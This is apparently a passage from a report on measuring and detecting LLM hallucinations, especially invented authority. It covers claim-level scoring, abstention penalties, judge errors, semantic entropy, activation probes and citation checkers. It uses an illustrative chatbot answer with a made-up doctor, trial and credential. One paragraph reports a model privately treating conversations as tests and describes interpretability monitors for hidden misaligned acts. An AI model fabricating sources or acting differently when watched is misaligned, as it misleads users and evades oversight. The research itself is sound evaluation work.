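The scale also works poorly for the most convincing errors. Suppose one reader of the migraine answer searches for Dr Marsh's trial, finds nothing, and rates the two statements about sources −2 and +2, for a score of −1. Another reader sees a journal, a year and a percentage, doesn't search, and rates the statements +1 and −1, which gives the same text a score of +0.5. The more an invented source discourages people from checking it, the more reliable the chatbot will seem, so a high score can mean either that the chatbot is reliable or that its users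 were fooled.

### Grading the five migraine claims

The table grades each claim in the invented migraine answer by all three meanings of severity. The distance scores follow the ERRORQUAKE scale, although Wang applies that scale to whole answers. The other grades are estimates, because nobody has tested these claims on patients or readers.

| Claim | Distance from truth | Consequence if acted on | Likelihood of belief |
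|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I have treated migraine for 20 years" | 3.5 | Low | Low |
| 2. Take 400 mg of magnesium a day | 0.5 to 1 | Moderate | High |
| 3. Dr Marsh is the authority | 4 | Low | High |
| 4. Her trial found 43% fewer attacks | 4 | Low | Very high |
| 5. Experts agree that it is safe with every other medicine | 3 | High | Moderate |

Grading by distance from the truth ranks the invented doctor and trial as worst, followed by the invented career. The magnesium advice ranks last because it is broadly right.

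Ranked by consequence, claim 5 is worst because magnesium can make some antibiotics less effective. The advice in claim 2 moves up to second because it gives a dose above the supplement limit without mentioning supervision. Cao and colleagues' scheme could record the missing caution as a safety concern, but Allaf and Ozcan's has no category for omissions. Under their rules, the 400 mg would probably count as an acceptable figure without a source. The doctor and the trial would go in their lowest tier.

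If the claims are ranked by how likely people are to believe them, claim 4 is the worst because it has a citation and a precise result. Claim 1 drops to last place, since most users know that an assistant has no patients. It would be much more believable from a chatbot that a company presents as a doctor. Claim 5 is harder to place because "experts agree" makes it more persuasive, but "every other medicine" is so sweeping that some readers would doubt it.

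The grade for one claim can also depend on the others. Suppose that 1,000 people who take one of these antibiotics read the answer, and that 300 of them would believe claim 5 if the answer named no doctor or trial. If these invented sources make the whole answer more convincing, so that 450 people believe claim 5, they have put another 150 people at risk, even though neither source mentions antibiotics. A grader who looks at one claim at a time would attribute all of the risk to claim 5 and rate the invented sources as harmless.

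The numbers in this example are made up, and based on Li and Aral's results for health questions, the real effect could be large or close to zero. To measure it, researchers would have to show people the same medical advice with and without invented sources, and record both how much people trust the advice and what they would do.

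## How factuality scores are computed

Developers and independent testers usually summarize a model's factual errors in one or two numbers. For long answers, they calculate the share of individual claims that are supported. For short questions with known answers, they count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Details of the calculation can reverse the ranking of two models, and an answer with invented authority can score well under either method.

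### Counting claims in a long answer

The claim-by-claim method became well known through *FActScore*, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They asked models for biographies and measured what share of the statements Wikipedia supported. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects and replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. Their automatic grader, SAFE, is a language model that goes through five steps:

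1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "her" with a name.
3. Discard claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Label the claim as supported or not supported.

If S claims are supported and N are not, the score is

precision = S / (S + N)

A discarded claim doesn't count toward S or N. FActScore also excludes refusals, so a model could score 100% by writing one short, safe biography and refusing to write the rest.

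Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of how much a model says. They choose K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain, and define recall as S/K, capped at 1. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

The long-answer test in HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, sets K at 32. Among the 2024 models they tested, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%, while Llama 3.3 70B had 52% and 75%. Llama's combined score was slightly higher, at 60.0 to 58.5, despite its much lower precision.

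### Scoring the migraine answer

Suppose a grader of this kind checks the five claims of the invented migraine answer. It finds pages that recommend 400 mg of magnesium, so it labels claim 2 as supported. It finds no trace of Dr Marsh or her trial, and it finds warnings about antibiotics that contradict claim 5. The precision then depends on which claims it counts:

| Claims counted | Supported | Precision |
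|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| All except the credential (claim 1) | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| All except the credential and Dr Marsh's standing (claims 1 and 3) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Only the medical advice (claims 2 and 5) | 1 of 2 | 50% |

Every exclusion raises the score, although each excluded claim gave the reader a false reason to trust the advice. Each exclusion can still be defended. "I have treated migraine for 20 years" is about the speaker, so there is nothing to search for, and it doesn't answer the user's question. Whether somebody is "the authority" on a treatment is partly a matter of opinion. A strict relevance filter might also discard the trial, because the user asked how to prevent migraine, not who had studied it.

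In the second step, the grader can drop the vague appeal to experts in claim 5 by rewriting the claim as "Magnesium is safe with every other medicine". The score stays the same because the claim is still false. If the answer had said "Experts agree that magnesium can interfere with some antibiotics", the grader would probably have labelled it supported after checking only the part about antibiotics.

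The score also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. Claim 4 could become three claims, about the trial's existence, its date and journal, and its result. None of these is supported, so the precision over all claims would fall from 20% to 14%. Padding the text with five true but useless sentences, such as "Magnesium is a mineral", would instead raise the precision from 20% to 60%, even though all the errors would remain.

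Recall does not solve this problem, and it can penalise a short, honest answer. With K set to 32 and the credential discarded, the migraine answer has an F1 of 0.056. An answer containing only the supported magnesium claim would have perfect precision, but its F1 would be only slightly higher, at 0.061. A target of 32 claims may suit an encyclopaedia article, but it is too high for a question that a doctor could answer in two sentences.

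Some newer tests of professional work no longer average over claims. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis runs Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal tasks. Its current version compares each document a model writes with the task's source files, and gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Under a rule like this, the migraine answer would score zero, however much padding it had. Someone still has to judge which errors are severe enough to be material.

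Another benchmark from the same company, AA-Briefcase, could give credit for an invented source. In this benchmark, models write reports and other business documents from a set of supplied files. The judge models that apply its pass-or-fail criteria receive the finished document but not the files it cites, so they are instructed to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed" and not to fail one because they cannot check its contents. This is fair to a model whose citations are genuine, but an invented reference, such as one to Dr Marsh's 2019 trial in *Cephalalgia*, would also look specific and well formed.

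### Counting right, wrong and abstained answers

Short questions each have one reference answer, so scoring them does not require splitting or discarding claims. It does require deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 5. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Common ways of scoring them give very different results:

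| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers as a share of all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 47% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 17% |
| Right minus wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Total with a confidence target of 75% | −85 | 10 |

Only accuracy favours A. It is also the usual headline figure, although it rewards guessing.

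The last row uses a rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p equals t and positive when p is greater, so a model should answer only when p is above t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the total is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so A's total is 50 − 135 = −85 and B's is 40 − 30 = 10. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points.

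B has the higher total when t is above about 0.22. Above 0.8, both totals are negative, and a model that declined every question would outscore both. But these totals assume that A and B give the same answers whatever the penalty. Stating t in the instructions is meant to let a model abstain more often when the penalty for errors is higher, and a tester can check whether it does by comparing its error rates at several values of t.

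Stating the target also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty for wrong answers is not disclosed, which model scores best depends on whose tendency to guess or abstain happens to suit that penalty. A model given the target could in principle score best under every penalty. Kalai and colleagues point to exams that have stated their penalties for wrong answers in the instructions, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

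They concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the user and the application. A false statement about drug interactions therefore receives the same penalty as a wrong date for a film.

They also want confidence targets in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs, not only in specialised hallucination tests. However, when Artificial Analysis announced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it defended penalties for wrong facts but noted that an attempt can be useful in coding. A programmer can run a faulty repair and see it fail, but a reader may have no similar way to test a false fact.

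Penalties for wrong answers do not discourage false appeals to expert authority when the answer itself is correct. AA-Omniscience, the company's test of factual knowledge, grades an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or an equivalent. If a question asked for the adult upper limit for supplemental magnesium, a model could answer "350 mg, as Dr Helena Marsh has shown" and probably get full marks.

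### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Three rows of the table above could each be reported as the "hallucination rate". Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model answered. Artificial Analysis divides it by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer.

The same answers can produce very different hallucination rates depending on the formula. In HalluLens's test of short factual questions, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 45% and the small Llama 3.1 8B had 48%, but GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions, while Llama declined 83%. Artificial Analysis's formula would give GPT-4o a rate of 91% and Llama a rate of 9% on the same results.

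Both calculations are legitimate. The first estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, which is what someone reading the answer wants to know. The second estimates how often a model answers when it can't answer correctly.

The second rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 25 of the questions on which it used to abstain. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 60 to 35, so its hallucination rate rises from 17% to 29%. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

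The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting this from its accuracy gives a score close to the 13 that the article reports.

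For long answers, an error rate can be the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain an error. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the document on safety tests that accompanied the model, reported both for conversations resembling those in ChatGPT. The share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for its predecessor o3, and 78% fewer of its responses had at least one major error. Most responses can contain an error even when the claim-level rate is low. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, 64% of answers with 20 claims will contain at least one.

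### Results in late 2026

AA-Omniscience tests models without search or other tools, with instructions to answer only if they are confident. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so it still often guesses when it does not know. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

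A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, at 1%. A model that declines to answer nearly every question will do well on this measure but be of little use for answering questions from memory.

Net scores have improved a great deal in a year. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models at its launch in November 2025, and only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. These scores are not directly comparable with those on v1.1, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the questions. But v1.1 is harder for most models, so the new questions cannot explain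 the rise to 67.

A net score can rise because a model has more factual knowledge or because it guesses less. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to greater knowledge, with a modest improvement in hallucination. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy the company had recorded, but it hallucinated more than the models that did best on that measure.

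Claude Fable 5.2's score may describe a combination of models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, Anthropic sometimes routes it to another model, and the label "Default Fallback" on the Fable 5.2 results indicates that the test allowed this. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an earlier version, Fable 5, such routing occurred in about 8% of tasks across its tests, mostly for scientific questions.

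Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues found that results barely changed when they ran the same questions ten times, but this does not show how much results would change with different questions. For a model with Fable 5.2's results, a random sample of 3,000 questions gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. The next two entries on the list are the same model at lower effort settings. They score 65 and 64, and differences this small are weak evidence about the effect of effort.

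Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, reports accuracy instead of a hallucination rate and gives no credit for abstaining. Its score is the average of four tests, which cover questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, questions about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at launch, 68.8%. The score can't be compared with an accuracy of 79% on AA-Omniscience because it combines such different tasks.

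### Errors of judge models

A language model grades the answers in most of these tests. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human graders on about 16,000 claims and found that they agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. OpenAI reported 75% agreement between people and the grader it used for GPT-5, and also found that the grader tended to catch more errors than people did. Because human graders make mistakes, agreement with them is an imperfect measure of a grader's accuracy, but at these rates the models could still be making many mistakes.

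A judge's mistakes distort scores more as models improve. Suppose a judge misses 20% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If 10% of a model's claims are false, its measured error rate will be 12.5%. If only 2% of another model's claims are false, its measured rate will be 6.5%, and about three-quarters of the rejected claims will be true. The first model's measured error rate would be only about twice the second's, although its actual rate is five times as high.

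Judging is easier when the judge has a reference answer, as in AA-Omniscience, where it compares each response with the reference and chooses one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A partially correct answer doesn't change the score, so a model that is unsure of the exact figure can give a rounder one without the penalty for an incorrect answer.

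Judging factuality is much harder without a reference or a search tool. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. The best system had an AUC-ROC of 0.77, so it would rank a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random sound one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rules limited entries to 13 billion parameters, so larger judges might do better.

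AA-Omniscience has changed its judge model more than once. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, which combines several tests. This is weak evidence that AA-Omniscience results stayed stable, because the test makes up only 15% of the current index. A five-point change in its results would move the index by 0.75 points.

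A single judge could also favour models from its own developer. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different companies in AA-Briefcase, but it uses only one judge in AA-Omniscience. The risk is smaller in AA-Omniscience because its answers are short, which leaves little room for a judge to prefer a familiar style.

### Wrong references and missing evidence

The reference answers can be wrong too. Bang and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and found that 2.8% of the answers in a sample were incorrect. An error rate that small hardly affects a comparison of weak models. But Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong, and if that test had the same error rate, up to 2.8 of those 12 percentage points could be due to wrong reference answers. Artificial Analysis corrected faulty and ambiguous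 questions for v1.1 but doesn't estimate how many remain.

For long answers, the evidence may be missing from the grader's sources. A grader limited to Wikipedia will mark a true claim as unsupported if no page mentions it. It gives the same label to Dr Marsh's trial, which does not exist, so readers cannot tell from the score whether a claim is obscure or invented. Searching the whole web fills many of the gaps but adds unreliable pages. If a website copied the migraine answer, a grader could find Dr Marsh there and mark the claims about her as supported.

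### Leaked questions and open benchmarks

Once a benchmark's questions are public, they may end up in the training text of later models, which can then score well by remembering the answers. To prevent this, HalluLens has a language model write 5,000 new questions for each evaluation, and scores varied by about one percentage point between versions of the test. The organisers of the Arabic competition never released their test questions, and instead ran the programs that teams sent in.

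Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps others private. For v1.1, it removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version. In October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the new public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so the two sets are about equally difficult. The comparison can't yet rule out leaks, because the models had little opportunity to train on the new questions. If scores later rise faster on the public set than on the private set, that would be a sign of leakage.

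Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that developers need tests they can run themselves, with open questions, code and scores. Otherwise developers have to submit model after model to a public leaderboard. Norman and colleagues cite a research team that submitted 200 models to a competition in 2015, more than all other entrants combined. If 200 equally good models were scored with a standard error of one point, the best score would be nearly three points too high by luck alone. Publishing the code that generates fresh questions, as Bang and colleagues did, meets much of the need for open tests without fixing a set of questions that models could memorise.

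Norman and colleagues also want subject experts to help design a benchmark from the beginning, instead of reviewing it at the end. They learned this from a small case study of their own, in which they wrote 64 questions about American elections and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the election questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves from public sources and brought in a physician only for the answers. AA-Omniscience takes a cheaper approach, in which software writes questions from authoritative publications and people review them. This works for facts with a single short answer but is less suited to advice, where an expert may be needed to notice that a magnesium dose lacks a caution or that a guideline has been retired.

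The same paper uses a stricter definition of hallucination than most scores do. It counts an unqualified statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. Unverified claims include those with no source and those whose source cannot confirm them. All five migraine claims fail this standard, including the magnesium advice, so the answer's precision is zero.

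## How hallucinated authority is detected

A detector has to judge a new answer without the correct answer that a benchmark grader often has, sometimes while the model is still writing. Among the main methods, repeated sampling only requires asking the model the same question several times. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, reference checkers require a bibliographic database, and detector models require thousands of labelled errors for training.

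Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks hallucinations above sound statements. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Repeated sampling

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time somebody asks for it. A model that is guessing should give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Comparing the wording would exaggerate the differences, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares meanings instead. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method takes four steps:

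1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, as judged by a second model.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares.

The formula is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is zero if all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

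Suppose somebody asks a model ten times how much Dr Marsh's trial reduced migraine attacks. Six answers say 43%, three say 31% and one says 50%. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten different figures would give H = ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. The detector flags an answer if H is above a threshold, which a developer can set using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the 43%.

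Suppose somebody asks ten times whether magnesium is safe with every other medicine, and the model answers yes every time. H is zero, so the false answer goes undetected. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The ten answers come from the same model, so their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. The high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found would go undetected for the same reason.

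The method also works less well on long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUC was 0.81 on trivia questions, 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.60 on long medical answers. Measuring the model's uncertainty about each next token in a single answer takes much less computation and worked about as well or slightly better on all three.

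Semantic entropy can even mislead on small models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that their right answers varied more in meaning than their wrong ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Cherif attributes this to the wrong answers converging on common misconceptions while the right ones framed the facts in different ways. A third of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed around misconceptions, so the test was unfavourable to semantic entropy.

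### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token as it works towards the next one. The recognition signals that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 suggest that these numbers carry information about whether a model knows a name. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented people, dates, citations and other entities during generation:

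1. They had models write long answers full of specific details. Some prompts asked for references, biographies or accounts of court cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
3. They recorded the activations for each token at a layer close to the model's output.
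4. They adjusted the probe until it gave high scores to hallucinated entities and low scores to everything else.

The probe's score for a token is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Each entity receives the score of its most suspicious token, because an error may occupy only part of the entity. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

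This simple version, called a linear probe, leaves the model unchanged and adds almost no computing time. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's own layers. These improve detection but can alter what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty that kept its output close to the original. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Trivia | Long factual answers | Long medical answers |
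|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The medical result is encouraging because the training data did not include those questions. But even a probe with a high AUC raises many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, it would flag 72 of them along with 90 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

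The AUCs measure agreement with Claude's labels, which were also imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and substituting "I don't know" when a token's score was too high. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

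### What probes miss

Probes for invented entities are weakest when every entity is real and only the relationship between them is false. For example, Haiku claimed that Andrej Karpathy wrote a famous paper that was by other researchers. A misgrounded citation is another example, because the author, title and journal can all be correct even though the source doesn't support the claim. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although their labels sometimes covered a whole false phrase. Their better probe also had an AUC of 0.88 on mathematics problems, which suggests that it had learned something about errors in general.

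A probe attached to one model can detect hallucinations in another model's text. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through a different model with a probe attached, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An open model could therefore check a closed model's output, though this means running both. However, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because small models have not learned some of the facts involved. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well an open model could check the leading models of late 2026.

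Probes transfer less reliably between types of question. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on trivia, but probes trained on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, tested 130 classifier designs and found that the best ones did not carry over from one benchmark to another. Plain accuracy can also be misleading when most of a text is correct, because a classifier can score well by marking very little. Preiß's classifiers reached up to 96% accuracy when marking the false parts of a text, yet they did not locate those parts precisely.

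### Translating activity into text

A probe gives a score for the one property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool that puts an activation into words. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns the activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about what the model is computing.

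Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test, although it did not mention this in its output. A similar description might one day reveal that a model is making up a doctor's name. But the describer is itself a language model, and training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so it could invent plausible details.

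Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of monitoring more weight. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that the team has moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Tools that translate a model's activity into text already support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The update mainly concerns misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and gives little indication of how well the tools would detect an invented reference.

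### Looking up references

Reference checkers work on text from any model. They extract the title, authors, journal and year, search for them in databases such as CrossRef and OpenAlex, and compare the closest record with the citation. A failed search does not prove that the work is invented, because the database may not cover it or the citation may contain a typing error. The checker in Naser's audit misclassified some real references.

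A failed search is stronger evidence when the database is more complete. If the database covers every 2019 issue of *Cephalalgia*, finding no trial by Marsh is strong evidence that the trial does not exist. Failing to find a hospital leaflet would prove very little. A successful search can also mislead, because Google Scholar sometimes lists works only because other papers cite them, and those works may not exist.

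Partial matches are harder to interpret. In Naser's scoring system, a citation gets 40 of the 100 points for a matching author and year, even if no word of the title matches. An invented paper that credits a real researcher and shares a third of its title words with one of that person's papers from the same year would score 60. Naser describes citations scoring from 50 to 64 as corrupted versions of real titles. They make up 31% of the citations classed as hallucinated, compared with 6% that resemble no indexed publication. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them outright, but both distorted and invented references can score 60.

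Conferences have begun to use such checkers. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Another conference, ICLR 2026, ran an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but reported a significant rate of false alarms. *HALLMARK* also notes that checkers differ in the errors they cover, such as missing papers or wrong authors, and that many were released without a common test.

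### CiteAudit

Developers can build a test for reference checkers by altering real citations. *CiteCheck* (2026) did this with 982 physics references. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, used both altered references and errors found in real manuscripts. Their own checker, also called CiteAudit, works in stages:

1. Extract the details of each reference from the PDF.
2. Accept the reference if it closely matches one that the system has already verified.
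3. Otherwise, search the web and have a judge model compare the results with the reference.
4. If the comparison fails, search scholarly sources such as Google Scholar and compare again.

The checker labels a reference as fake if it finds no matching work or if an important detail is wrong. A real paper with the wrong author can therefore count as fake. The table shows the share of fake references that each system caught and the share of genuine ones that it wrongly flagged:

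| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: genuine flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

The *CiteAudit* paper treats GPTZero's identical catch rates on altered references and real errors as evidence that the altered references resemble real errors. But the false alarm rates differ between the two sets. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the altered set but flagged nearly half of the genuine references in real manuscripts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised fewer false alarms on the real manuscripts. Messier formatting in real manuscripts could explain the GPT-5.2 result but not the Claude one. The comparison with general-purpose models is also uneven,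 because they did not reliably search the web even when instructed to.

CiteAudit's false alarm rate of 5.2% is a bigger problem in most published literature, where fakes are far rarer than the 14% among the references from manuscripts. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, of which 300 are invented, a rate close to what Zhao and colleagues estimated for three of their four collections. CiteAudit would catch about 285 of the invented references and flag about 5,100 genuine ones. Some of those genuine references would contain wrong details worth correcting, but a person would still have to review thousands of warnings to find the invented papers.

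This version of the checker does not compare the citing sentence with the text of the cited work, although the paper is subtitled *You Cited It, But Did You Read It?* A misgrounded citation would therefore pass if its details were correct. The prosecutor's replacement authority, *R v JTB*, is a real case, so a checker of this kind would accept it whatever propositions she attributed to it.

### Filters that need no database

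Naser tested three cheaper ways of sorting references. Two of them apply the reasoning behind repeated sampling, since models are more likely to agree on a real paper than on an invented one:

- **Agreement between models.** Of the titles that only one of the ten models cited, 16.5% matched a database record. The share was 87.4% for titles cited by two models and 95.6% for those cited by three or more.
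- **Repetition by one model.** Naser ran each prompt three times. Citations that appeared once matched a record in 28.6% of cases, and those that appeared at least twice did so in 88.9%.
- **The text of the citation.** A classifier examined 27 features, including the number of authors and the length of the journal's name, and reached an AUC of 0.876.

The first two results may be too favourable, because they probably include answers to the prompts that supplied a list of papers. Models choosing from the same list of real papers would often pick the same ones, and one model given the list three times would often repeat its choices. Either filter may not work as well on references that models produce from memory.

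Both filters also favour famous papers. A specialised paper that only one model cites would fail the agreement test even if it were the right source. An invented reference that had spread through published papers could pass it, because several models might have learned the reference from those papers.

When Naser tested the text classifier on models that were not in its training data, its average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. References labelled as hallucinated tended to have fewer authors, and only 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones. These labels came from the strict cut-off of 80, which most of the real but imperfectly matched papers did not meet, so the classifier partly learned to recognise untidy references. Naser suggests using it to decide which references to look up first, which is a more suitable use than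 deciding which ones are fake.

### Detector models

A detector model is a language model trained to find errors in text. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on about 90,000 examples, most of them correct answers into which GPT-4o had inserted an error. Given a task and an answer, the model labels the type of hallucination, marks the false words and suggests a correction. The version with 14 billion parameters correctly judged whether an answer contained a hallucination 89.1% of the time on a test set built in the same way as its training data.

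It did much worse on factual errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was 35.9% for single wrong facts and 26.9% for confused or incomplete ones. It often labelled answers with these errors as free of hallucination, mainly because it lacked the necessary knowledge. A detector can find a contradiction by reading the text closely, but to recognise a wrong date it needs access to the right one.

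Cherif's HalluScan compares six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models. Three of the methods gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones, at least in some of the tests, so Cherif reversed their scores. The last column shows the AUC without that step:

| Method | How it judges an answer | Published AUC | Without reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its own claims | 0.69 | 0.69 |
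| Self-consistency | Compares five sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Entailment | Tests whether claims follow from the available text | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups five sampled answers by meaning | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Judge model | Another model assesses each claim | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Retrieval | Tests claims against retrieved passages | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The last column is closer to what someone would get by using these methods on new answers, because they could not know in advance which scores to reverse. Reversing the retrieval scores made the overall result worse. The retrieval method gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a score of about 0.94. That is a poor result for this setup, but it does not show that searching for evidence is useless. The SAFE grader, which also relies on searches, agreed with people on 72% of claims.

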